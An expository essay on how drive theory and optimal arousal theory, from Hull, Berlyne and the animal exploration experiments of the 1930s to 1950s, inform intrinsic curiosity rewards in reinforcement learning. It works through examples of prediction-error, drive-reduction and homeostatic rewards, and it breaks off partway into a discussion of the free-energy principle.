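# Drive theory and optimal arousal theory as foundations for computational models of curiosity

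## Curiosity and the idea of an intrinsic reward

Curiosity is the motivation to seek information for its own sake. Psychologists have studied it in people and other animals since the late nineteenth century. Since about 1990, computer scientists have built versions of it into artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Much of that work has roots in two older psychological theories, drive theory and optimal arousal theory.

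Both theories try to explain why people and animals are willing to work, pay or suffer for information that brings no outside benefit. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, mentions adults who risk an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys that give up juice for information about future rewards. According to *When knowledge hurts*, starlings and pigeons also prefer to know in advance, and people will spend money or physical effort to learn a lottery result immediately, even though nothing can change it.

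In *Knowledge and surprise*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) describes an especially clean case, an experiment by Hsee and Ruan. They left people in a room with a box of trick pens. Ten pens had red stickers and always gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, ten had green stickers and never did, and ten had yellow stickers and might or might not. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green pens combined.

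According to drive theory, not knowing is itself unpleasant, much like hunger. A person clicks the yellow pen to end the uncertainty and is rewarded by the relief.

According to optimal arousal theory, people and animals seek a moderate level of stimulation and find both too little and too much unpleasant. A person alone in a dull room has too little stimulation, and a pen that might give a shock provides more.

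Nagel points out that anyone who wanted only variety could have gotten it from the red and green pens. This counts against a simple explanation based on boredom, but not against a version of optimal arousal theory in which uncertainty is itself stimulating.

### What counts as curiosity

Curiosity has no generally accepted definition. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, find growing agreement that curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information and does not serve some further goal. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, quote William James, who called curiosity "the impulse towards better cognition", but use the looser "drive state for information". They are wary of requiring that the motive be intrinsic, because an observer often can't tell whether it is. A monkey that works for a look out of its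 cage may expect to see something useful, or natural selection may have given monkeys a general policy of gathering information because doing so is usually beneficial.

Experimenters can remove part of this doubt. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, two monkeys saw a cue that signalled the probability of a reward. They could then uncover a second cue about that reward by holding their gaze on a mask. Looking didn't change whether or when the reward came, so it gained them nothing in the task. The design can't rule out a habit formed in situations where early information did help, so "no outside benefit" has to mean no benefit in the current situation.

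In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of his 1966 *Science* paper, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne (1970) defined curiosity more narrowly, as the discomfort of lacking adequate information. This is a good definition for a drive theorist, but it makes drive theory true of curiosity by stipulation, whereas the broader definition leaves open whether the theory is true.

### Berlyne's distinctions

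Berlyne's distinction between perceptual and epistemic curiosity has outlasted many related theories. Novel, surprising, complex or ambiguous sights and sounds arouse perceptual curiosity. Epistemic curiosity is a desire for knowledge, by which Berlyne meant information that a person stores as ideas and can use later. A dog that turns towards a strange noise shows perceptual curiosity, and a reader who wonders who wrote an unsigned poem shows epistemic curiosity. Berlyne thought epistemic curiosity was mainly human. Modirshanechi and colleagues find the boundary blurry, since a lasting memory of a strange noise is arguably knowledge too, and other animals also acquire knowledge.

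Berlyne's distinction between specific and diversive exploration is more important for the two theories. Specific exploration is a search for information about one thing that has aroused curiosity, while diversive exploration is a search for any kind of stimulation, typically out of boredom. Kidd and Hayden illustrate specific exploration with monkeys working at a mechanical puzzle, and diversive exploration with rats wandering into unfamiliar parts of a maze.

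Berlyne distinguished curiosity from something like aesthetic taste by showing people pairs of figures, one more complex than the other, and asking which they wanted to see again. They tended to choose the more complex figure after viewing the pair for a second or less, and the simpler one after three seconds or more. He explained that a brief glimpse leaves curiosity unsatisfied, more so for the complex figure, while a longer look satisfies it and something like aesthetic taste then guides the choice. This explanation is an inference, but complexity alone can't account for the reversal, since only the viewing time changed.

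Kidd and Hayden write of "diversive curiosity", but Berlyne held in his 1966 paper that diversive exploration probably had nothing to do with curiosity. On his usage, a theory could be right about curiosity without explaining why bored animals explore.

Berlyne thought curiosity depends mainly on what he called collative variables, such as novelty, surprise, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity, though he accepted that brightness, colour, loudness and any link with food or pain also matter. He chose the term, from "collate", because these variables all depend on "comparison of information from different stimulus elements", as quoted by Oudeyer and Kaplan in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* The elements may be parts of one picture, or a present sight and a remembered one.

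In one of his experiments, he showed people two drawings of animals side by side for ten trials of ten seconds each. One drawing stayed the same and the other changed. As the trials went on, people spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing, even though only its relation to what they had already seen had changed.

A stimulus can also be high in one collative variable and low in another. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare two strings of letters, one that repeats the pattern AAAB and one that is random, with A appearing 75% of the time. B is rarer than A in both strings, and therefore more novel. In the random string B is also more surprising, but in the repeating string, anyone who has spotted the pattern expects each B as firmly as each A, so B is not surprising.

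### Reinforcement learning and the place of reward

Computational models of curiosity mostly use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is called its environment. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, such as a robot's position in a maze. It takes an action, such as turning left, then enters a new state and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy to collect more reward.

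A good move may pay off only much later, and so the agent doesn't simply chase the next reward. It tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of all the rewards to come. Usually the designer discounts later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 7 now and a reward of 10 two steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only 6.4, so the agent should take the 7.

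Some agents also learn a world model, a set of predictions about where each action leads. The simulated agents of Gruaz and colleagues build theirs by counting outcomes. They start by assuming that all outcomes are equally likely, and give that assumption the weight of one observation. For example, if an agent in a world with four states has tried an action three times and ended up in the same state each time, it gives that outcome a probability of (3 + ¼) / (3 + 1), or about 0.81, and divides the rest equally among the other three states. A world model lets an agent plan ahead and gives it the expectations it needs to be surprised.

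*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Barto, 2012) argues that all reward signals arise inside the animal. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward reaching the agent from the environment, which has led many people to think that the method can deal only with rewards from outside the animal or robot. Barto argues that they have misread the diagram. The agent is only the component that learns from reward, and its environment includes the rest of the animal's or robot's body and brain. When a thirsty animal drinks, the water comes from outside, but the animal's nervous system produces the reward signal.

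Curiosity can also be explained in terms of reward. If the brain can generate a reward signal from water and the animal's thirst, it can also generate one from a noise and the animal's surprise at it. The learning procedure is the same in both cases. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own knowledge or experience rather than from success at an outside task. Food, money and points in a game are the usual examples of extrinsic reward.

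People often confuse intrinsic motivation with internal motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a child who works hard at homework in the hope of getting a good job one day. This motive is internal to the child but extrinsic, because the work is a means to something else. A child who does the same homework because the problems are fun is intrinsically motivated. By the same reasoning, a robot's reward for keeping its battery full is internal but not intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan count a reward as intrinsic if it depends only on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean.

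Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards and sees a continuum instead. Eating contributes to evolutionary success quite directly, while play and exploration contribute through a longer and less certain chain of causes. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Barto explains why such rewards evolved, while Oudeyer and Kaplan explain how to calculate them. The second question is more useful for a program, which has no evolutionary history.

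Intrinsic reward matters to engineers because external rewards can be rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player earns the first points by following a precise route of ladders and ropes to a key. Nagel cites an estimate that random actions would reach the key about once in 500,000 attempts. Until then, an agent without intrinsic reward has no reward to learn from.

### Prediction error and entropy

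A designer has to measure surprise or uncertainty to turn it into a reward. Prediction error is the distance between what an agent's model predicted and what happened. Suppose a robot predicts that a lamp will have a brightness of 0.2 and a buzzer a loudness of 0.9, and then measures 0.5 for both. It was wrong by 0.3 and 0.4, so its prediction error, measured as straight-line distance, is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

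Practice reduces some prediction errors but not others. For example, if a light is on (1) or off (0) at random, half the time each, an agent that has learned the odds and predicts 0.5 is still wrong by 0.5 every time. Guessing "on" or "off" does no better on average, because the agent is then wrong by 1 half the time. Unpredictability that no amount of learning can remove is called irreducible uncertainty.

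Entropy measures uncertainty before the answer arrives. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It rises as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly matched.

Berlyne ran two experiments whose results fit this measure. He showed people literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors. Beside each name was a number, supposedly how many schoolteachers out of a hundred had picked that author. People were more curious when there were three names rather than two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly spread. With made-up votes of 90 and 10, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A 50–50 split gives 1 bit, and an even three-way split gives about 1.58.

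The quotation has only one real author, so the uncertainty is the reader's. Berlyne therefore called it subjective uncertainty. Telling the reader who the author is removes all of it. But seeing a flash of the random light removes only the uncertainty about that flash, and the next one again carries 1 bit.

*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports similar evidence about uncertain rewards. All four monkeys in the experiments valued advance information more when the coming reward was more uncertain. Among the human participants, 12.4% individually showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction and 1.8% in the opposite one, while the rest showed no significant effect either way.

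### Five objects

An invented example lets us compare different intrinsic rewards with simple arithmetic. An agent can attend to one of five objects at each time step, and each step spent on an object counts as a visit. The agent predicts what it will observe, and its prediction errors are as follows.

| Object | Error before one visit | Error after one visit | Further visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | No change |
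| Puzzle | 0.5 | 0.4 | Falls by 0.1 per visit, to zero |
| Hard book | 0.9 | 0.89 | Falls by 0.1 per visit once the agent has solved the puzzle |
| Random light | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| Television static | 1.0 | 1.0 | No change |

The agent needs five visits to solve the puzzle. Until then, it can understand almost none of the book, which relies on what the puzzle teaches. The light comes on at random half the time, and the static is random too. Four such lights flickering independently would produce the same error as the static, since √(4 × 0.5²) = 1.0.

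## Drive theory: exploration as relief from an unpleasant state

Psychologists first developed drive theory to explain how hunger, thirst, pain and sex affect behaviour. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale who tried to derive the behaviour of mammals from a set of mathematical principles, developed its most influential version. According to Psych Web's *Competence Motivation*, Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and 1940s. It did not include a separate curiosity drive. Other psychologists added one after finding that well-fed animals would work, learn and put up with electric shocks for a chance to explore.

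### Hull's system

In Hull's theory, a bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces a drive. A drive is an internal state, usually unpleasant, that energises behaviour until something reduces the drive. Barto traces this idea to homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for how the body keeps quantities such as temperature close to the levels an animal needs to survive.

Drive makes an animal active but doesn't determine what it does. The psychologist Donald Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, called it "an engine but not a steering gear". The steering comes from habits, which are learned connections between a stimulus and a response. In 1949, Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, gave the strength of a habit after N evenly spaced rewards as

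habit strength = 1 − 10⁻ᵃᴺ

where a is a constant that experimenters have to estimate. If a is 0.03, for example, habit strength is about 0.50 after 10 rewards, 0.75 after 20 and 0.87 after 30. Each reward adds less than the one before.

Hull then multiplied habit strength by drive and three other factors to get what he called the reaction potential, the strength of an animal's tendency to respond:

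reaction potential = drive × habit strength × V × K × J

V grows with the intensity of the stimulus, K grows with the size of the reward, and J shrinks as the delay before the reward gets longer. The animal responds only if the reaction potential is above a threshold.

Suppose that V, K and J are all 1, the threshold is 2, and a rat's habit of running down an alley for food has a strength of 0.75. When the rat is hungry, its drive is 8 and its reaction potential is 6, so it runs. After a large meal, its drive falls to 2 and its reaction potential to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so it stays where it is. Its habit is as strong as before, but its drive is too low to make it run.

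An experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto describes, fits this part of the theory. Rats that had learned to run to food while hungry slowed down as soon as Mollenauer tested them when they were well fed. They didn't first need to learn that food is less rewarding on a full stomach.

In Hull's account of learning, a fall in drive that closely follows a response strengthens the habit of making that response in the same situation. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, the reward is the fall in hunger.

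Gondra, who studied Hull's unpublished manuscripts, found that in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) Hull hesitated over whether the bodily need itself has to fall or the internal stimulation that the need produces. In his 1949 version, Hull referred to a fall in the nerve signals characteristic of a need. The distinction matters more for curiosity than for hunger, because an unanswered question isn't a bodily shortage but might produce a kind of tension that the answer relieves.

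Animals also work for things that don't directly reduce any drive, which Hull explained by secondary reinforcement. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies a fall in drive becomes rewarding itself, so a rat may come to work for the click of a food dispenser. Hull's system could explain exploration in the same way, without a separate drive to explore. If exploring has often led an animal to food, new places could themselves become rewarding.

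### Animals that work to explore

In a 1930 study, reprinted in Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931), Henry Nissen tested whether rats have a drive to explore. Each of 20 male rats started in a small compartment and could leave it only by crossing an electrified grid. The grid led to a large box divided into 32 squares, with winding pathways, wood shavings, wooden blocks, corks and a rubber mat. Nissen let the rat explore for about ten seconds after each crossing and then put it back at the start.

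In 20 minutes the rats made 120 crossings, an average of six each. Nissen took them straight from cages with plenty of food and water. This was essential to the design, since hungry rats might have crossed in search of food. *On what motivates us* (Morris, Grehl and colleagues, 2022) incorrectly describes the rats as hungry.

For comparison, well-fed rats that crossed to reach food averaged 2.7 crossings, and rats with plenty to drink that crossed to reach water averaged 3.7. Sexually active males that crossed to an empty compartment averaged 2.95. Nissen thought his result not entirely reliable because the rats varied so much, and Glickman (1958), in *Reinforcing Properties of Arousal*, called it statistically insignificant. By the usual modern standard, the comparisons with food and the empty compartment would be significant, but the one with water would not.

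The effect was small. Warden described the exploration scores as extremely low, whereas ten mother rats that crossed the grid to reach their newborn litters made between 7 and 37 crossings each.

Experiments on monkeys gave clearer evidence. In 1950, Harry Harlow and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle to unlatch, with no food or water as a reward. Barto reports that over many hours the monkeys learned to open it without mistakes. According to Glickman, making them hungry seemed to interfere with their learning.

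The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* describes another experiment, in which monkeys faced a board with pairs of metal screw eyes, one red and one green. Only the red ones could be removed. Within a few sessions, the monkeys were reaching for the red ones and rarely touching the green, although they gained only a few seconds of handling. In other experiments, monkeys kept manipulating such devices throughout ten-hour sessions.

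In Robert Butler's 1953 experiment, monkeys learned to choose correctly between two stimuli when the reward was a brief look out into the laboratory. *Stimulation Drives* reports that monkeys learned to tell yellow from blue for a reward of this kind, and that they would hold a spring-loaded door open for several hours a day, day after day, to watch a lively scene. They were especially keen to see other monkeys, so some of this behaviour may have been social, though that doesn't explain the results with the screw eyes.

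Montgomery's experiments challenged Hull most directly, because they used exploration as a reward, as other experiments used food. Glickman reports that in 1954 Montgomery's rats learned a maze when the correct route gave them a limited time to explore a second, more complex maze. A year later, Montgomery and Segall used the same reward to teach rats a discrimination problem. *Stimulation Drives* describes one such experiment, in which rats learned to choose between two levels of brightness when the reward was 60 seconds in a maze. The chance to explore had reinforced learning, which Hull thought only a fall in drive, or something associated with one, could do.

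### Why secondary reinforcement was not enough

Nissen had already considered an explanation based on secondary reinforcement. Hunger makes a young animal move about, which brings it both new sights and food. Novelty might then become rewarding because it has so often come before a meal.

Curiosity appears too early to be convincingly explained as a learned association with food. According to *Stimulation Drives*, infant rhesus monkeys start handling objects within days of birth, and by two or three months they learn to solve simple problems for the chance to handle something. They have been fed since birth, so some association with food is possible, but they have had little time to build a strong one.

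After months of complete visual deprivation or severe visual restriction, animals raised without normal vision pressed a lever for light at extremely high rates. This behavior is harder to explain as a learned association between seeing and food, because the animals had never seen their surroundings.

Curiosity also lasts too long to be explained by secondary reward. Barto points out that a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward often accompanies it again, while the chance to explore needs no such renewal. This argument is weaker for Butler's monkeys than for Harlow's, because people feed laboratory monkeys. A meal might therefore regularly follow a view of the laboratory, but it does not regularly follow opening a latch.

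Another possible explanation in Hull's system was based on fatigue. Hull held that every response leaves some inhibition against repeating it, which fades with time. This might explain why rats in a maze tend to vary their route. In a 1918 experiment by Karl Lashley, 25 of 49 rats chose the correct turn on their first trial and found food. The reward should have made them repeat the turn, but only eight did so on the next trial. The inhibition left by the first turn may have outweighed the effect of the reward.

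In 1952, Montgomery tested this explanation with a cross-shaped maze. He started the rats alternately from opposite ends, so making the same turn twice took them to different places. Glickman reports that the rats consistently went to the place they had visited less recently, even though this meant repeating the turn. Inhibition of the turn itself couldn't explain why they repeated it.

Hunger might also energise exploration directly, since Hull thought that at least some drives partly energise habits learned under other drives. But experiments on hungry rats have had conflicting results. Glickman cites two in which hungry rats explored a maze more than fed rats, two in which hunger or thirst made little difference, and two in which it reduced exploration. *Stimulation Drives* attributes part of the conflict to experimenters counting all movement as exploration, and concludes that hunger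 probably does increase curiosity. Even so, hunger can't be the source of curiosity in animals that have just eaten.

The psychologist Judson Brown argued in 1955 that Hull's theory could still accommodate most of these results, and Glickman agreed, as long as the argument was only about behaviour. An experimenter rarely knows an animal's whole history, so a defender of the theory can always suppose some earlier association with food. But this defence doesn't predict when an animal will explore.

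### Adding a drive to explore

The obvious way to fit exploration into drive theory was to add curiosity to the list of primary drives. This kept Hull's principle that reducing a drive is rewarding, but dropped the idea that every drive comes from a bodily need such as hunger or thirst. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive, Butler a visual exploration drive and Montgomery an exploratory drive.

Proposing a new drive for every new reward explains very little. Glickman cites Dalbir Bindra's complaint that this practice would produce a long and meaningless list of names. Hebb suggested that a single drive could cover exploring, investigating and handling things. But even a single drive is useful only if it helps predict when exploration will rise and fall, and theorists had two quite different ideas about when it does.

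In the homeostatic version, the drive works like hunger, building up while an animal lacks stimulation and falling when the animal gets it. Berlyne proposed a different version in papers from 1950 and 1954. Psych Web quotes his description of curiosity as a drive "aroused by novel stimuli and reduced by continued exposure". On this view, an animal is not curious until it encounters something new.

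| | Homeostatic drive | Berlyne's early curiosity drive |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Enough stimulation of any kind reduces exploration in general | Exposure to a thing reduces curiosity about that thing |
| Recovery | Exploration returns after time in dull surroundings | Another novel thing revives exploration immediately |
| Deprivation | Longer deprivation produces more exploration | Deprivation alone arouses no curiosity |

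Studies of satiation mostly favour Berlyne. When experimenters put a new object in a rat's cage, the rat sniffs and touches it, but its interest drops sharply within the first few minutes. *Stimulation Drives* reports that a second new object revives the investigation immediately, and that chimpanzees behave in much the same way. If the rat had lost interest because it had had enough stimulation, it should have ignored the second object too.

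Studies of deprivation favour the homeostatic version. *Stimulation Drives* describes an experiment in which monkeys spent two, four or eight hours in an empty, lit box before the experimenters unlocked a small door with a view of a monkey colony. The longer the monkeys had been shut in, the more often they opened the door. Monkeys kept in the dark for longer periods, up to eight hours, also pressed a lever more often for a flash of light. Rats that can control the light in their cages give themselves a nearly constant amount each day, much as they might regulate their food.

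Berlyne's version could explain some of this if a long time in an empty box makes an ordinary view seem new again. Novelty alone less easily explains why a rat would keep its daily amount of light so steady.

The evidence on whether exploration recovers between sessions is mixed. Glickman cites studies in which exploration fell during a session and had fully recovered by the next, studies in which it also fell from one session to the next, studies in which it didn't fall at all, and a few in which it rose. Montgomery himself had obtained three different results.

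Some of the disagreement probably comes from the procedures. In one study, rats explored a new place more and more when they could choose whether to enter it, but explored less during each session when the experimenter put them there. The homeostatic version predicts that exploration recovers with rest, but Berlyne could explain this too. He applied Hull's idea of inhibition to looking and listening, so some of an animal's lost interest would return as the inhibition faded.

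The two versions may describe different behaviour. Berlyne's drive fits what he later called specific exploration, and the homeostatic drive fits the diversive exploration of a bored animal. *Stimulation Drives* favours a drive for stimulation and change over a curiosity drive, and suggests that animals may learn about the world only as a side effect of seeking stimulation.

### Is curiosity unpleasant?

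Exploration looks like a drive because it fades with exposure and increases with deprivation. But drive theory also holds that the state that causes exploration is unpleasant, and lever-pressing experiments with animals can't provide much direct evidence about that.

Hebb describes an experiment by Bexton, Heron and Scott that comes closer. They paid students $20 a day to do nothing, with very little to see, hear or touch. The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy and wanted almost any kind of stimulation. Some asked 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a recorded talk for six-year-olds about the dangers of alcohol. One student left the study to do hard labour for $7 or $8 a day.

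Hebb accepted that an exploratory drive could explain most of this behaviour, provided the drive was essentially a tendency to seek varied stimulation. The results fit the homeostatic version much better than Berlyne's, because a talk can't be very novel the fifteenth time someone hears it.

The best evidence for Berlyne's version is that an unanswered question can feel unpleasant. The people who clicked Hsee and Ruan's uncertain pens behaved as they might if not knowing was itself uncomfortable. Psych Web describes George Loewenstein's proposal that gaps in our knowledge motivate us, and adds that curiosity grows as we feel closer to filling the gap. Hull's formula can also explain this, because J is larger when the reward is nearer. Curiosity would then feel strongest just before the answer, as hunger often does just before a meal.

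Drive theory was also general. Hull's rules for learning and performance apply to any drive, so adding curiosity didn't require a new theory of learning. In *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), Brown still thought Hull's theory, with other people's improvements, was probably the most useful theory of motivation available, though he accepted that it might be inadequate.

### White's critique

Robert White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, argued against counting exploration, manipulation and activity as drives. As Barto summarises his argument, these behaviours differ so much from hunger and thirst that including them would make the idea of a drive unrecognisable. White instead grouped them under what he called effectance motivation, a need to deal effectively with one's surroundings. He thought the older theories of drive were incomplete, not completely wrong.

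One of White's objections is that exploration meets no tissue need, since a bored animal's body doesn't obviously lack anything the way a starving animal's body lacks food. A drive theorist can reply that the original list of drives already included sex and the avoidance of pain, and that a rat escaping a shock isn't making up a shortage either. Hull's 1949 rule also refers to a fall in nerve signals, and those signals might come from something other than a bodily deficit.

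This reply makes the theory harder to test. Experimenters can change a rat's hunger by changing the hours since it last ate, but if they infer curiosity only from the fact that an animal explores, the drive can't explain the exploration. Measuring hours of confinement solves this problem for the homeostatic version. Berlyne's version needs a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on how much the animal explores.

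White also pointed out that exploration has no consummatory act, meaning a final act such as eating that ends the search. Interest usually just fades. This objection is weaker, because Hull's rule requires a fall in drive, not a consummatory act. For Berlyne, looking at the novel thing reduces the drive, and his definition allows this to happen gradually. Some curiosity does end abruptly, for example when a reader learns who wrote a poem.

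The most serious objection is that exploration can be rewarding even when it increases the drive. Animals seek out novelty, which is supposed to arouse their curiosity, when they could avoid it and have no curiosity to relieve. And if a low exploratory drive feels like boredom, it is strange to say that animals explore to reach that state.

The homeostatic version can be defended well against White's objection because it treats boredom as a high level of drive. Montgomery's rats may have arrived with an unmet need for stimulation, which the new maze reduced. The objection is a much bigger problem for Berlyne's version, which explains why an animal investigates a novel object already in view, since doing so can reduce its curiosity, but not why the animal went looking for something novel in the first place.

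Suppose a rat's curiosity drive is 1 in a familiar place, jumps to 5 when it enters a new maze, and falls to 2 after a minute of exploring. If only the fall counts, the rat gets a reward of 3 for going in. If the rise also counts, as a penalty, the total is −4 + 3 = −1, and the rat would have done better to stay where it was. Under Hull's rule, a fall in drive strengthens the response before it, so a follower of Berlyne could argue that the later fall is enough. But then it would be worthwhile for the rat to arouse a drive just to reduce it again, which is odd if exploration is supposed to be relief from an unpleasant state.

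Fear makes the problem worse. Glickman describes an experiment from about 1870 in which Charles Darwin put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag and left it in a monkey enclosure. The monkeys were frightened of snakes, but one after another they came over and peeped in. A drive theorist could say that each look reduced their curiosity more than it increased their fear. But without separate measurements of curiosity and fear, drive theory could explain the monkeys staying away just as easily.

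People who seek out puzzles raise the same difficulty, and Berlyne's later theory allowed a moderate rise in arousal to be pleasant in itself.

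## Exploration rewards built on drive theory

Drive theory doesn't tell a programmer exactly what to reward. Suppose that an agent's prediction error plays the part of its curiosity drive, so that the worse its predictions, the more curious it is. The programmer could reward the agent for keeping its error low, for reducing it, or for finding things that raise it. Each of these rewards is a possible translation of "curiosity is a drive", but they produce very different behaviour. For the five objects in the earlier example, a first visit would bring these rewards:

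| Object | Minus the error | Fall in the error | The error itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hard book | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Random light | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Television static | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Agent's choice** | Wall | Puzzle | Static |

If the reward is minus the error, the agent goes to the wall and stays there. The puzzle would be just as rewarding once solved, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted errors before then would total about 1.31, while the wall produces no error. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a similar reward, a constant divided by the error, as a motivation to seek the familiar. They think it matches something in people, but accept that it usually won't make an agent explore.

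If the reward is the fall in error, the agent starts with the puzzle and earns 0.1 on each of five visits. It can then understand the book, which earns it another 0.1 on each of nine visits. After that it has nothing left to learn, so every object gives a reward of zero.

The fall in error has to be measured on the same thing. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against comparing an agent's error now with its error a moment ago, because a robot that turned from a leaf blowing in the wind to a white wall would get a large reward without learning anything. In the example, turning from the static to the wall would count as a fall in error of 1.0, ten times what the puzzle offers. If the programmer also ignored rises in error, the agent could switch between the two forever and collect a reward of 1.0 on every second step.

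If the reward is the prediction error itself, the agent watches the static. Without the static, it would choose the hard book. It would then earn the most reward by never solving the puzzle, because solving it would make the book understandable and end the reward.

Hull held that a fall in drive strengthens behaviour, so only a reward for a fall in error is drive reduction in his sense. Many of the best-known "curiosity" bonuses in machine learning reward the error itself, which reverses his principle. They reward exploration that increases the drive, and White's objection to drive theory was that such exploration can be rewarding.

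### Drive reduction as a reward

Engineers have often applied Hull's idea to more ordinary needs. Barto describes robots that monitor their fuel or temperature and convert drive reduction directly into a reward signal. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) worked out the mathematics of such a reward and credited Hull as their inspiration.

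They represent an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. One point in this space is the setpoint, the ideal state. The drive, D, grows with the distance from the setpoint, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive:

reward = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose the drive is the distance in degrees from a body temperature of 37 °C. An animal at 36 °C that warms itself to 36.8 °C gets a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it instead overheats to 38.5 °C, its reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A rise in drive therefore counts as a punishment, which Hull's rule for learning didn't specify.

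The return is the discounted sum of these rewards:

return = [D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Each later level of drive appears twice. For example, D(1) appears once as −D(1) and once as +γD(1), which together make −(1 − γ)D(1). Likewise, the two terms in D(2) make −(1 − γ)γD(2). Collecting all the terms gives

return = D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

The agent can't change D(0), its initial drive, so it can increase the return only by reducing the discounted sum of later drive. An agent rewarded for reducing its drive therefore gains nothing by raising it just to lower it again.

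Suppose an agent's drive goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, with γ = 0.9. The agent first gets a reward of −1 and then a reward of +1, which is worth only 0.9 because it comes a step later. The return is −0.1, which matches the formula (0 − 0.1 × 1). If the drive had stayed at 0, the return would have been 0, which is better.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward depends only on where the drive starts and ends. A drive that climbs from 0 to 100 and comes back is then no worse than one that stays at 0. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which every climb cancels a descent, and they conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. Their derivation shows that an animal with this reward needs to discount, but animals may discount for other reasons too.

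The derivation matters for curiosity when an agent's drive is its error on whatever it is looking at. Such an agent goes through the same sequence when it visits the static and then returns to the wall. Over time, rewarding decreases in error and punishing increases has the same effect as rewarding low error, so the agent ends up at the wall.

A better choice is to define the drive as the agent's total error on all five objects, including those it isn't looking at. This total starts at 2.9. The light and the static always contribute 1.5, so the agent can reduce the drive only by solving the puzzle and then reading the book.

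Even this agent wouldn't look for new things to learn. Suppose it has learned everything it can and finds a closed box with another puzzle inside. Opening the box adds 0.5 to its total error, and five visits to the new puzzle then remove 0.1 each:

−0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) ≈ −0.13

The agent should leave the box closed. Montgomery's rats, by contrast, learned one maze for the chance to explore another. If the programmer counts only the falls, the return is about +0.37 and the agent opens the box. The behaviour therefore depends on whether meeting something new is penalised, a question that was also a problem for Berlyne's early version of the curiosity drive.

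The homeostatic version of the exploratory drive avoids the problem. Suppose the drive is a lack of stimulation, currently at 3, that grows by 1 with every step in dull surroundings. If opening the box brings it down to 0, the agent gets a reward of 3 for opening the box and −1 for waiting. The agent explores to relieve boredom, and its uncertainty isn't part of the reward.

Keramati and Gutkin say their theory applies only to rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, and they list novelty among the rewards it doesn't yet cover. Later work, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, has also concentrated on bodily needs.

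Their theory does allow for one kind of exploration. They discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop when the cue appeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. In the theory, an animal will accept some extra drive now if that prevents more drive later. Similarly, an agent might put up with the uncertainty of exploring a strange building today to avoid getting lost in it tomorrow. But this agent would be exploring for a practical benefit, which most definitions of curiosity exclude.

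Another of their experiments is a problem for any reward based on relief. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount put directly into the stomach, although both reduced their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the coming relief from taste and other sensations in the mouth. If so, the reward is expected relief, and the expectation can be wrong, as with saccharin. An artificial agent has a similar weakness, because it can only measure its uncertainty with its own model and so gets as much reward for confidently accepting a false answer as for finding the true one.

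### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

The free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, comes closest to rewarding low uncertainty. According to this theory, living things act and perceive in ways that keep their surprise low. Surprise here has a technical meaning:

surprise = −ln p

where p is the probability that the agent's model gives to what it observes. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

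An agent usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. As *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* explains, it can instead calculate a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. By reducing free energy, the agent also limits its surprise.

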